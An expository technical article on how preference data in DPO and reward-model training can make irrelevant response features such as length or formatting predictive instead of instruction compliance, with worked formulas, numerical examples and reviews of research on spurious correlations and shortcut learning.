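# When preference optimisation rewards irrelevant content differences instead of instruction compliance: causes and detection

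## Preference pairs, rewards and what counts as following an instruction

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training, usually a late one, in which a model learns from comparisons between responses. Each comparison uses a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use these pairs to teach a model many things at once, including doing what the prompt asks. But the two responses rarely differ only in how well they do what the prompt asks.

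*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a preference pair with irrelevant differences. A model answers the prompt "Write a story and end it with The devil is in the details" twice, retelling Little Red Riding Hood once and Hansel and Gretel once. Only one story ends with the required sentence, so it becomes the chosen response. But the stories also differ in plot, characters and hundreds of smaller details of wording, and the label does not show which difference matters. Cheng and colleagues argue that the irrelevant differences interfere with learning to follow instructions, and they support this with training experiments on deliberately introduced differences. The two stories form an independent pair because the model produced them separately. Cheng and colleagues prefer revised pairs, in which the chosen response is a minimal correction of the rejected one, in this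 case the same story with the right ending.

### Where the pairs come from

Labels come from people, judge models (language models prompted to score or compare responses) or verifiers (programs that check whether a response meets a constraint).

For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time. Each ranking yields every possible pair of responses, so ranking four responses gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36.

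In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead of contractors to rate responses. For each of about 64,000 instructions, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler method, used to train a Japanese and English model. The developers sampled four responses per prompt from the model itself and, for most prompts, asked a judge model for a single helpfulness score from 1 to 10, covering usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, provided that the best scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. To limit length differences, they also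 dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. They had no similar filter for differences in plot or tone, and the scoring criteria do not mention constraints by name.

Verifiers give a much narrower signal. AutoIF, the method of *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024), runs several checking functions on each response. In each preference pair, the chosen response passes more than half of them and the rejected response passes none. Some developers combine different sources of preference pairs. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using pairs for instruction constraints that people constructed and annotated by hand, as well as writing pairs that a reward model scored.

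### From labels to rewards

A training method needs a rule that connects labels to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point. Suppose that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for how good it is. The probability that a labeller prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is then

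$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e \approx 2.718$, turns any number into a probability. The probability that the first response is preferred depends only on the reward margin, which is the first response's reward minus the second's. A margin of 0 gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and a margin of 2 gives the first response an 88% chance.

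A reward model is a network that estimates $r$ from preference pairs. Developers often build it from the language model itself, with an added layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\phi(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs in the dataset, $x_i$ is the prompt of pair $i$, $y_i^+$ is its chosen response, $y_i^-$ is its rejected response and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for diverging from its initial version.

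Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the same goal, high reward minus a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, and write down the model that meets it best:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The reference model $\pi_0$ is normally a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before this stage, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in a reward margin. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the model under training $\pi_\theta$ (parameters $\theta$) in place of the ideal one, and the loss becomes

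$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+\mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right)$$

The implicit reward of a response is $\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$. It is positive if training has made the response more probable.

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen story from −300 to −295 and lowered that of the rejected story from −310 to −315. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. The reward margin is therefore 1, and the loss for this pair is $-\log \sigma(1) = -\log 0.731 \approx 0.313$. At the start of training, the model and its reference agree, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value for LLM-jp-4,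 the same shift gives a margin of 5 and a loss of about 0.007, so the pair has almost no further effect on training.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each training step on the pair therefore affects the probability of every token in both stories, including those about the wolf and the gingerbread house, although the required ending is only six words long. These formulas have no term for whether a response followed the instruction. The model gets information about compliance only through the label, which is one bit about two entire texts.

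### What compliance means

A response complies if it does what the instruction asks. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) divide a user's input into a request, which sets the task, and constraints, which are conditions the response must meet. They hold that a response must answer the request substantively as well as meet the constraints. In the example, the task is to write a story and the constraint is the final sentence. A response containing only that sentence doesn't comply because it skips the task, and neither does a charming Hansel and Gretel that ends with a different sentence, because it misses the constraint.

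Following an instruction is different from general quality. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) defines instruction following as correctly parsing an open-ended instruction and adhering to its requirements, and contrasts it with superficial qualities such as an engaging tone. When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models, contractors rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and separately recorded whether a response failed at the task and whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction.

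Training data often combine instruction following with other qualities, even when it was scored separately. Cui and colleagues gave instruction following its own score, but one of the reward models they trained used the average of all four scores. With that average, a response that scored 3 for instruction following and 5 for everything else would get 4.5, and would rank above a response that scored 5 for instruction following and 4 for everything else, which would get 4.25.

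A program can check whether a response meets some constraints. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 25 types of these constraints for the IFEval benchmark, including an exact closing phrase, a word count, a number of bullet points and a response entirely in capitals. They avoided requests such as "write with a funny tone", for which the standard is unclear.

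Even checking for an exact phrase can produce errors. A plain text comparison fails an email that ends with the right sentence in bold, because the text includes the asterisks that mark bold type. IFEval therefore has a strict check and a loose one. The loose check also passes a response that would pass with its asterisks, first line, last line or any combination of these removed. The email then passes, but an answer that is over its word limit may also pass once its first line is removed. Both checks test only the constraint, so neither tests whether the text before the closing sentence is a story.

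### Irrelevant to one instruction, required by another

An irrelevant feature is a property of a response that does not affect compliance with the instruction at hand. Many papers call it a spurious feature. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the prompt, which makes blanket lists of bad features risky. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) names several surface features that reward models can favour and gives a simple measure for each. Most of them have a counterpart among the constraints in IFEval:

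| Feature | How to measure it | Constraint that makes it relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Characters in the response | At least, around or at most N words |
| Paragraphs | Line breaks | N paragraphs |
| Overlap with the prompt | Share of the response's tokens that also occur in the prompt | Repeat the request before answering |
| Bold type | Double asterisks | At least N highlighted sections |

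Capitals and bullet points also affect compliance only when the prompt specifies them. Little Red Riding Hood written in all capitals still complies with a prompt that asks only for the story, but the ordinary version fails if the prompt requires all capitals. Using three bullet points is a matter of taste in most answers, but a mistake when the prompt asks for exactly four.

Length is the clearest case because the same two responses can swap labels when the prompt changes. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) uses the prompt "Give me information about Coco Gauff", which a few sentences or several pages could answer. A 300-word limit resolves that ambiguity. The paper's method adds such limits to existing preference pairs. If the chosen response has 400 words and the rejected one 250, a new copy of the prompt receives a limit between the two, and the 400-word response becomes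 the rejected one. A reward model that always favours the longer response gets the new pair wrong, and one that always favours the shorter response gets the old pair wrong, so a model must use the prompt to get both right.

When an instruction sets no explicit length limit, it is less clear how length should affect the reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be long, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for more detail. A reward model that ignored length entirely would probably be a bad one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a more sensible target for mathematics questions, which is that length should not affect the reward when correctness is the same. The same idea applies to instructions if we hold compliance fixed instead. Two equally good responses that differ only in irrelevant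 features are tied, so the reward margin between them should be zero.

### Three faults that look alike

People who complain about irrelevant differences in preference data often conflate three faults that need different fixes. Suppose we have 1,000 pairs made from prompts like the one about the devil and the details.

Irrelevant variation may be unrelated to the label. For example, Little Red Riding Hood may appear as often among the rejected stories as among the chosen ones. Training on any single pair still favours one plot over another, but these effects roughly cancel across the dataset. This noise slows learning about endings, and more pairs should help.

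An irrelevant feature can also predict the label when every label is correct. Suppose all 1,000 chosen stories have the right ending, and 900 of them are longer than the rejected stories they are paired with, perhaps because a stronger model wrote them. Training can then lower the loss by favouring length. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation, assuming that the preference depends only on "core" features and that the spurious ones merely correlate with it in the training data. Adding more pairs from the same source does not remove the problem, because they will have the same correlation.

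The choice of models that write the responses matters. Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same family so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues theoretically that spurious features emerge more readily when the data come from a few pairs of models than from a larger and more varied pool.

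Other labels are wrong. In 100 of the 1,000 pairs, the labeller chose a story that lacks the required sentence because it read better. Zeng and colleagues suspect a similar problem in older datasets, and they show a pair with no discernible difference in quality whose label may reflect only a preference for length. Human annotators agreed on only 66% of comparisons in one such dataset, AlpacaFarm, and 63% in another, MT-Bench, where random choice would give 50%. Zeng and colleagues then built their own dataset, filtering and editing pairs until one response was objectively better at following the instruction. Expert annotators agreed on 94% of these pairs.

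High agreement would not prove the labels right, since labellers who share a preference for long answers will agree with one another and make the same mistakes. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which studies a rhetorical construction in research papers, suggests that training can turn even a slight preference among raters into a strong habit of the model.

A correlated feature and a biased labeller are hard to tell apart from the results alone. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model's scores for 4,000 outputs rose strongly with length. Labellers who like length for its own sake would produce that pattern, but so would accurate labellers whose better responses happened to be longer. For the 1,000 stories, a verifier that checks the last sentence would find the 100 bad labels, but the winning stories would still tend to be longer. Matching the lengths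 within each pair would remove length as a clue but leave the bad labels in place. A dataset can easily need both repairs, because labellers who wrongly favour long stories also make length a better predictor of the label.

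## How preference data make irrelevant features predictive

As with the longer stories, an irrelevant feature can predict correct labels if it appears more often on one side of the pairs than the other. This happens most easily when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones.

To save the cost of a judge, some developers deliberately take two models from the same family and always label the larger model's response as chosen, relying on the larger model usually being better. The idea that such pairs give a useful training signal is called the delta learning hypothesis. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* works out a side effect on features unrelated to quality.

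### One model on each side

Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bold type. Suppose the model behind the chosen responses uses it in a share $p_c$ of them, and the model behind the rejected responses in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only the bold type now has to guess which response is the chosen one. If just one response has bold type, they pick that one, and otherwise they toss a coin. The two models write separately, so the guesser's accuracy is

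$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

With rates of 70% and 20%, the pairs divide as follows:

| | Rejected response has bold type | Rejected response lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response has bold type | 14% | 56% |
| Chosen response lacks it | 6% | 24% |

The guesser is right in the 56% of pairs where only the chosen response has bold type, and in half of the 38% where both responses or neither have it. Its accuracy is therefore 75%, or one half plus half of the 50-point gap. If rejected responses used bold type more often, the guesser would pick the response without it, so its accuracy depends only on the size of the gap.

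The result holds even if the models don't write independently, although the derivation assumes they do. In any dataset, the share of pairs where only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share where only the rejected one has it, equals $p_c - p_r$. The formula therefore also applies to revised pairs and judge-labelled pairs, as long as the rates come from counting the feature separately in the chosen and rejected responses.

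Adding more pairs from the same two models leaves the accuracy at 75%, because each model still produces the feature at the same rate. Several features together can predict the preferred response much better than one. If three independent features each appear in 70% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones, a guesser who picks the response with more of them is right about 90% of the time. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* also measured such features in real pairs and found that style alone could separate preferred from rejected responses almost perfectly in one case.

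An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose half the prompts are mathematics questions, where the chosen side uses bold type 70% of the time and the rejected side 20%, and the other half are stories, where the rates are reversed. Both sides then have an overall rate of 45%, and bold type predicts nothing across the dataset. But a model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so it can learn to favour bold type in mathematics and plain type in stories, a rule that is right 75% of the time in both.

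### Drawing from several models

Pooling examples from different pairs of models weakens the effect because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. Accuracy becomes one half plus half the size of the average gap. Suppose three pairs supply equal numbers of examples, with gaps in bold type of +50, −30 and +10 points. Bold type would predict the label with 75%, 65% and 55% accuracy in the three separate datasets. The average gap is 10 points, so accuracy in the pooled dataset would be only 55%.

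The average gap in an irrelevant feature between chosen and rejected responses vanishes completely only if the label depends solely on relevant features and the irrelevant feature is unrelated to them across the pool. A judge that favours bold type violates the first condition, however many models write the responses. The second fails if stronger models tend to write longer answers, because the chosen responses will then be longer on average even with a perfect judge. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* acknowledges this case but leaves a full treatment to future work.

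The models also have to be mixed within each kind of prompt. A dataset that takes its mathematics answers from one pair of models and its stories from another uses four models, but the answers to each kind of prompt still come from a fixed pair.

A fixed ranking of models also makes irrelevant features predictive. The paper sorts the nine models in its own pool into three tiers and always labels the higher-tier response as chosen, so top-tier responses are never rejected and bottom-tier responses always are. Even if no single habit predicts the label well, a combination of habits that identifies a top-tier model would. Using a judge to compare the actual responses avoids this, because a strong model's response can then be rejected.

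### From prediction to weight in the reward

A feature can predict the label on its own without affecting the reward. If long stories usually have the right ending, length predicts the label, but it adds nothing for a model that can detect the right ending. Length affects the reward only if the model still gives it weight when it can use both features.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyse this for a simplified form of DPO in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, and Moya and colleagues build on the result in *Selective Tie Learning*. In the simplified form, the reward is a weighted sum of features. With one relevant and one irrelevant feature, the reward margin of a pair is $w_c\Delta_c + w_s\Delta_s$, where $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the learned weights, $\Delta_c$ is the chosen response's value of the relevant feature minus the rejected response's, and $\Delta_s$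 is the same difference for the irrelevant feature.

Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line, $\sigma(z) \approx \frac12 + \frac{z}{4}$, with an error below 0.02 for margins up to 1. With this approximation, the average loss is lowest when

$$v_c w_c + k\,w_s = 2m_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad k\,w_c + v_s w_s = 2m_s$$

where $m_c$ and $m_s$ are the averages of $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_s$, $v_c$ and $v_s$ are the averages of their squares, and $k$ is the average of the product $\Delta_c\Delta_s$. Solving for the irrelevant weight gives

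$$w_s = \frac{2\,(v_c m_s - k\,m_c)}{v_c v_s - k^2}$$

The numerator contains the two routes that the paper identifies. The first is a mean difference. If chosen responses are longer on average, $m_s$ is positive and raises the weight on length from the first training step, when all margins are still zero. The second is leakage, which occurs when differences in length correlate with differences in compliance, so that $k$ is not zero. Leakage can give length a weight even if chosen and rejected responses are equally long on average.

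Moya and colleagues describe leakage as weight meant for relevant features ending up on irrelevant ones, but the minus sign in the formula makes the effect less intuitive. Suppose that in half the pairs the chosen response meets one more constraint than the rejected one and is one unit shorter, and in the other half it meets two more constraints and is one unit longer. The average length difference is zero, and the formula gives weights of 1.33 for compliance and −0.67 for length. The fit penalises length because this evens out the margins, making them exactly 2 in every pair. Leakage by itself can therefore make a model penalise a feature that correlates with compliance.

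Both terms are usually present, and they have opposite signs. They cancel when $m_s/m_c = k/v_c$, that is, when the chosen responses are longer by exactly the amount we would expect from their better compliance.

### Does the reliance survive unlimited data?

Moya and colleagues' main theorem is that a mean difference or leakage "generically" gives the irrelevant feature a non-zero weight. "Generically" here means except when the two terms cancel exactly, which happens for a vanishingly small share of possible combinations of averages. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) put the conclusion more strongly in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, writing that trained models come to care about every feature that correlates with true value in the training data, even with unlimited data and no wrong labels.

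The unlimited-data part rests on splitting a trained model's error into estimation error and shift error. Estimation error comes from having a finite sample and shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. Shift error arises when the irrelevant feature stops predicting quality in use, and to a first approximation it depends on the learned weight times the change in the feature's mean difference. More pairs from the same source reduce only the estimation error. This is correct, but it takes the learned weight as given. If the best possible fit gives length a weight of zero, a model trained on unlimited data will not rely on length.

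By a standard argument, irrelevant features should get zero weight. With a weighted-sum reward, DPO amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the true reward depends only on relevant features, and the pairs vary enough to separate the features, then logistic regression recovers the true weights as data grow, and these are zero for irrelevant features.

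In a variant of the 1,000 story pairs, one story in each pair has the required ending and the other lacks it, and the compliant story is longer in 900 pairs. The labeller picks the wrong story in 10% of pairs, regardless of length.

| | Labeller chose the compliant story | Labeller chose the other story |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant story is longer | 810 | 90 |
| Compliant story is shorter | 90 | 10 |

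The longer story wins in 820 pairs, so length alone predicts the label with 82% accuracy. But the odds that the compliant story wins are nine to one in both rows, so length adds no predictive information once compliance is included. The best fit therefore gives compliance a weight of $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ and length a weight of exactly zero.

The formula gives the same result. If we code each difference as +1 when the chosen story is the compliant (or longer) one and −1 when it is not, then $m_c = 0.8$, $m_s = 0.64$, $k = 0.8$ and $v_c = 1$, so the numerator is $2(0.64 - 0.8 \times 0.8) = 0$. The theorem excludes such exact cancellations as negligible, but this one is not a coincidence. The same labels produce all the averages, so the averages cannot take arbitrary values. If labels follow a Bradley-Terry model that depends only on relevant features, and margins are small, the two terms always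 cancel.

### Which assumption has to fail

Length keeps its weight only if at least one of the conditions above fails. The table below changes one condition at a time in the story example, with unlimited pairs in the same proportions. The last column gives the probability that the fitted model assigns to the longer of two equally compliant stories, which should be 50%.

| Condition | Weight on compliance | Weight on length | Preference for the longer story in a tie |
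|---|---|---|---|
| As above, 10% random label errors | 2.20 | 0 | 50% |
| Labeller also likes length, with a weight of 1 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 73% |
| Correct labels, but the model misjudges which story complies in 20% of pairs | 1.39 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Correct labels, very long training | Grows without limit | 1.10 | 75% |
| Compliant story is always the longer one | 1.10 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Penalty on large weights, $0.05(w_c^2 + w_s^2)$ | 1.02 | 0.48 | 62% |

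The simplest case is a biased labeller. A model fitted to that person's labels accurately learns their bias, and more labels from the same person only make the estimate of that bias more precise.

The misjudged endings probably matter most for language models. Length is easy to measure, whereas checking a constraint can require counting sentences or comparing a phrase word for word. If a model's internal signal for compliance is unreliable, length provides extra information about which story complies, and the best predictor uses it. In the example, length gets the larger weight, so the model will rank a long story without the required ending above a short one with it. This weighting best predicts the labels, even though it rewards a failure to follow instructions. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a related trade-off for linear regression,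 where relying on an irrelevant feature can improve performance on new data from the same distribution.

Random label errors removed the reliance on length, but oddly, it returns when every label is correct. With some errors, compliance has a best finite weight, and once the fit reaches it, a bonus for length only makes predictions worse. Without errors, the data are separable, meaning some combination of weights ranks every pair correctly. A larger compliance weight then always lowers the loss, so the weight keeps growing and training never reaches a minimum. A bonus for length raises the margin in 90% of pairs and lowers it in 10%, and gradient descent brings the length weight to about 1.10. No pair compares two equally compliant stories of different lengths, so nothing in the data pushes the length weight back to zero. The straight-line approximation misses this effect because it holds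 only for small margins.

If the compliant story is always the longer one, no amount of data can show whether the labeller cares about compliance or length. Training that starts from zero weights gives the two features equal weight. A penalty on large weights also spreads weight across correlated features, because two medium weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one. Stopping training early can have a similar effect. The $\beta$ in DPO does not have this effect in the simplified model, where it only rescales the weights.

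Most of the experiments in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* break at least one of these conditions:

- In its main linear experiments, the simulated labels depend partly on the irrelevant features, although the theory assumes that they don't.
- In its neural network experiment, ten relevant features each equal the true quality plus noise as large as the quality signal itself. A single shortcut feature follows quality with about 40 times less noise than signal, so it is by far the better guide. Accuracy on test pairs with the shortcut reversed stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.
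- In its language model experiment, on choosing between hotels, the better hotel always wins and the irrelevant attributes have a correlation of 0.99 with quality.
- In a small reward-learning experiment, the irrelevant feature and one of the relevant features always change together.

In one variant of the linear experiments, where the labels depend only on the relevant features, the irrelevant weights rose, overshot the predicted value and then drifted down over 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins growing too large for the approximation, but slow convergence towards zero could also produce this pattern. Another linear experiment is harder to dismiss. Its labels also depend only on the relevant features, which have a correlation of 0.75 with the irrelevant ones. When the correlation was reversed, accuracy stayed just below chance with up to 50,000 pairs. The fit caps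 the overall size of the weights, which would move some weight to the irrelevant features, but a cap alone seems unlikely to push accuracy below chance.

Reliance on irrelevant features is therefore not inevitable with unlimited data, but it can occur even when the labels are accurate. Real preference data probably fail several of the conditions at once, so the practical warning about collecting more of the same data is sound. The remedy depends on which condition fails. If the compliant story is always longer, for example, the dataset needs pairs in which it is not, or ties, which Moya and colleagues add to the training data.

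### One model, an accurate verifier and too few pairs

Sampling both responses from the same model removes differences between generators, and labelling them with an accurate verifier prevents a labeller's tastes from influencing the labels. A systematic bias can remain if the feature and compliance are correlated in the model's writing. For example, long stories might digress and miss the required ending. Comparing how often the feature appears in the model's compliant and non-compliant responses would reveal this bias. If the two rates are equal for every irrelevant feature, no such feature predicts the label better than chance in a large dataset.

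In a small one, some will do so by luck. Suppose we have 10 pairs and 1,000 irrelevant features, and each feature favours one of the two responses in each pair at random, independently of the others. One story has more dialogue, say, or an earlier mention of the wolf. The chance that a given feature favours the chosen response all 10 times is $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. A feature that favours the rejected response all 10 times is equally useful, since a model can give it a negative weight, so the chance of a perfect predictor is 1 in 512. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 features is perfect is then

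$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{512}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.86$$

On average there will be about two of them. Counting only features that always favour the chosen response would give 62%.

Each additional pair halves the chance that any one feature perfectly predicts the labels by coincidence, so perfect matches soon become unlikely. With 20 pairs, the 86% chance falls to about 0.2%. Imperfect matches remain likely in larger datasets. With 100 pairs, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 1,000 features agrees (or disagrees) with 65 or more of the labels. With 10,000 pairs, the most predictive feature typically agrees (or disagrees) with just under 52% of them.

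Combinations of features are a greater danger than single features. Even if none of the features has anything to do with compliance, a weighted sum of 1,000 of them can usually fit any set of labels on up to 1,000 pairs, and has about an even chance of fitting the labels on 2,000. Real features overlap (longer stories tend to have more paragraphs, for example), which lowers the effective number of features, but a story has far more than 1,000 properties that a language model could pick up.

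An irrelevant feature can predict preference by coincidence even in a dataset with tens of thousands of pairs, because few of those pairs may teach a particular constraint. For example, only ten might ask for a fixed final sentence. The other pairs help only if they contradict the coincidence or teach the model to check endings in some other way.

Reducing the number of irrelevant differences also makes coincidences less likely, as adding pairs does. If the chosen story is a revision of the rejected one and only 10 irrelevant features still vary, the chance of a perfect coincidence in 10 pairs drops from 86% to 2%. This assumes that the reviser doesn't consistently change any irrelevant feature in the same way. If the reviser lengthens every story, length predicts every label, however many pairs there are.

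Compliance also predicts all 10 labels, because the verifier is accurate. A rule based on the ending therefore fits the 10 pairs as well as a rule based on a feature that matches the labels by chance. Which rule the model adopts depends on how the optimiser reaches a solution.

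## Which features training learns first

Gradient descent starts from initial weights and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss. When two features predict every label, the one whose weight grows faster supplies most of the reward margin.

### Why the larger difference gets more weight

Take the weighted-sum reward again, with margin $M = w_c\Delta_c + w_s\Delta_s$, and suppose that every chosen story has the required ending and is also longer than the rejected one. Either feature alone would rank every pair correctly. But on the scale that the model uses internally, the compliance difference is 1 and the length difference is 3. The loss on each pair is $-\log\sigma(w_c + 3w_s)$, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights as follows:

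$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + \eta\,\sigma(-M)\cdot 1 \qquad\qquad w_s \leftarrow w_s + \eta\,\sigma(-M)\cdot 3$$

If both weights start at zero, the length weight is always three times the compliance weight. Length then contributes $3w_s = 9w_c$ to the margin and compliance contributes $w_c$, so length accounts for 90% of the margin however long training lasts. The size of a difference affects its contribution twice, because a larger difference makes its weight grow faster and is also multiplied by that weight. In general, an irrelevant difference $k$ times as large as the relevant one contributes a share $k^2/(1+k^2)$ of the margin, which is 80% for $k=2$ and 99% for $k=10$.

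Here is how the model ranks new pairs once training has reached $w_c = 0.5$ and $w_s = 1.5$:

| New pair | Compliance difference | Length difference | Margin | Probability given to the compliant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant story much longer, as in training | 1 | 3 | 5 | 99% |
| Same length | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Compliant story slightly shorter | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 44% |
| Compliant story much shorter | 1 | −3 | −4 | 2% |

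The model fits its training pairs almost perfectly, but it ranks a compliant story below a non-compliant one whenever the compliant story is more than a third of a unit shorter. A third of a unit is a ninth of the usual length gap in training.

"Size" here means how strongly a feature changes the numbers inside the network, which has little to do with how much the feature matters to a reader. The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam, which most developers use for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. In this example, Adam would give the two features equal weights, so length would supply 75% of the margin instead of 90%. The model would still misrank the last pair in the table.

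A revised pair with no length difference has $\Delta_s = 0$, so its gradient on the length weight is zero. If all the training pairs are like this, the length weight stays at zero and compliance supplies the whole margin. For the same reason, revised pairs do not directly remove a length weight that the model already has. If half the pairs are revised and half have the threefold length difference, the model at first learns length faster than compliance. Later, only the revised pairs keep a sizeable gradient, because the others already have large margins.

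On this half-and-half mix, the model doesn't rank the last pair in the table correctly until it is about 97% confident on the revised pairs. As training continues indefinitely, the model approaches ranking by compliance alone, but slowly. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a similar case, in which the ratio of the irrelevant weight to the relevant one can shrink as slowly as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time.

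### When some pairs contradict the shortcut

Real datasets usually contain exceptions, such as a compliant story that is shorter than the non-compliant one. These should help the model learn compliance, because length alone can't predict which story is preferred in those pairs. In the last section's example with correct labels and 10% exceptions, the compliance weight grew without limit while the length weight settled at 1.10.

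Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added noise features to that two-feature example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each of their 1,000 training examples had one feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and 298 columns of random numbers. They trained a linear model with the logistic loss, then tested it on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on the test, even though the perfect feature alone was enough to classify every example correctly.

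The model used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the exceptions by their random numbers. When some weighting classifies every example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A feature that is ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight, so using the shortcut and memorising some noise requires smaller weights overall than using the perfect feature. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when there are few exceptions, there are enough noise features, and the shortcut's scale is large enough. It can happen even with fewer weights than examples.

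The same mathematics applies to preference pairs with a weighted-sum reward. Two independently written stories also differ in names, scenery and phrasing, which gives the model plenty of noise to memorise. A handful of short compliant stories may therefore do less to discourage a preference for length than we hope.

Compliance is also harder to compute than length because it depends on the prompt and the response together. For example, capitals are right when the prompt requires capitals and wrong when it requires lower case. This pattern is an exclusive-or (XOR). In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a small neural network learning an XOR rule when a simple shortcut also predicts the label. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and that the shortcut then suppresses learning of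 the XOR rule. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the XOR rule if the shortcut were absent.

Their proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows. With a constant share, they report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR rule but retains the shortcut. A pretrained language model is better placed than this network because it may already represent whether a response meets a constraint.

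### One multiplier for every token

In DPO, the features are not separate columns with their own weights. The training signal reaches the model through the probabilities of individual tokens. Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the loss, which for a single pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})\;-\;\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})\right]$$

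Here $M$ is the implicit reward margin, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The factor $\sigma(-M)$ is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair incorrectly by a large margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a large margin. This factor weights the pair as a whole, and the formula has no separate weights for individual tokens.

Suppose each story is 400 tokens long and the required ending takes up seven. At the start of training, with $\beta = 0.1$, all 800 terms have the same multiplier, 0.05, and the ending supplies less than 2% of the terms for the chosen story. *TD-DPO* (2026) identifies the same weakness in dialogue for autism interventions, where a short span can decide whether a response succeeds.

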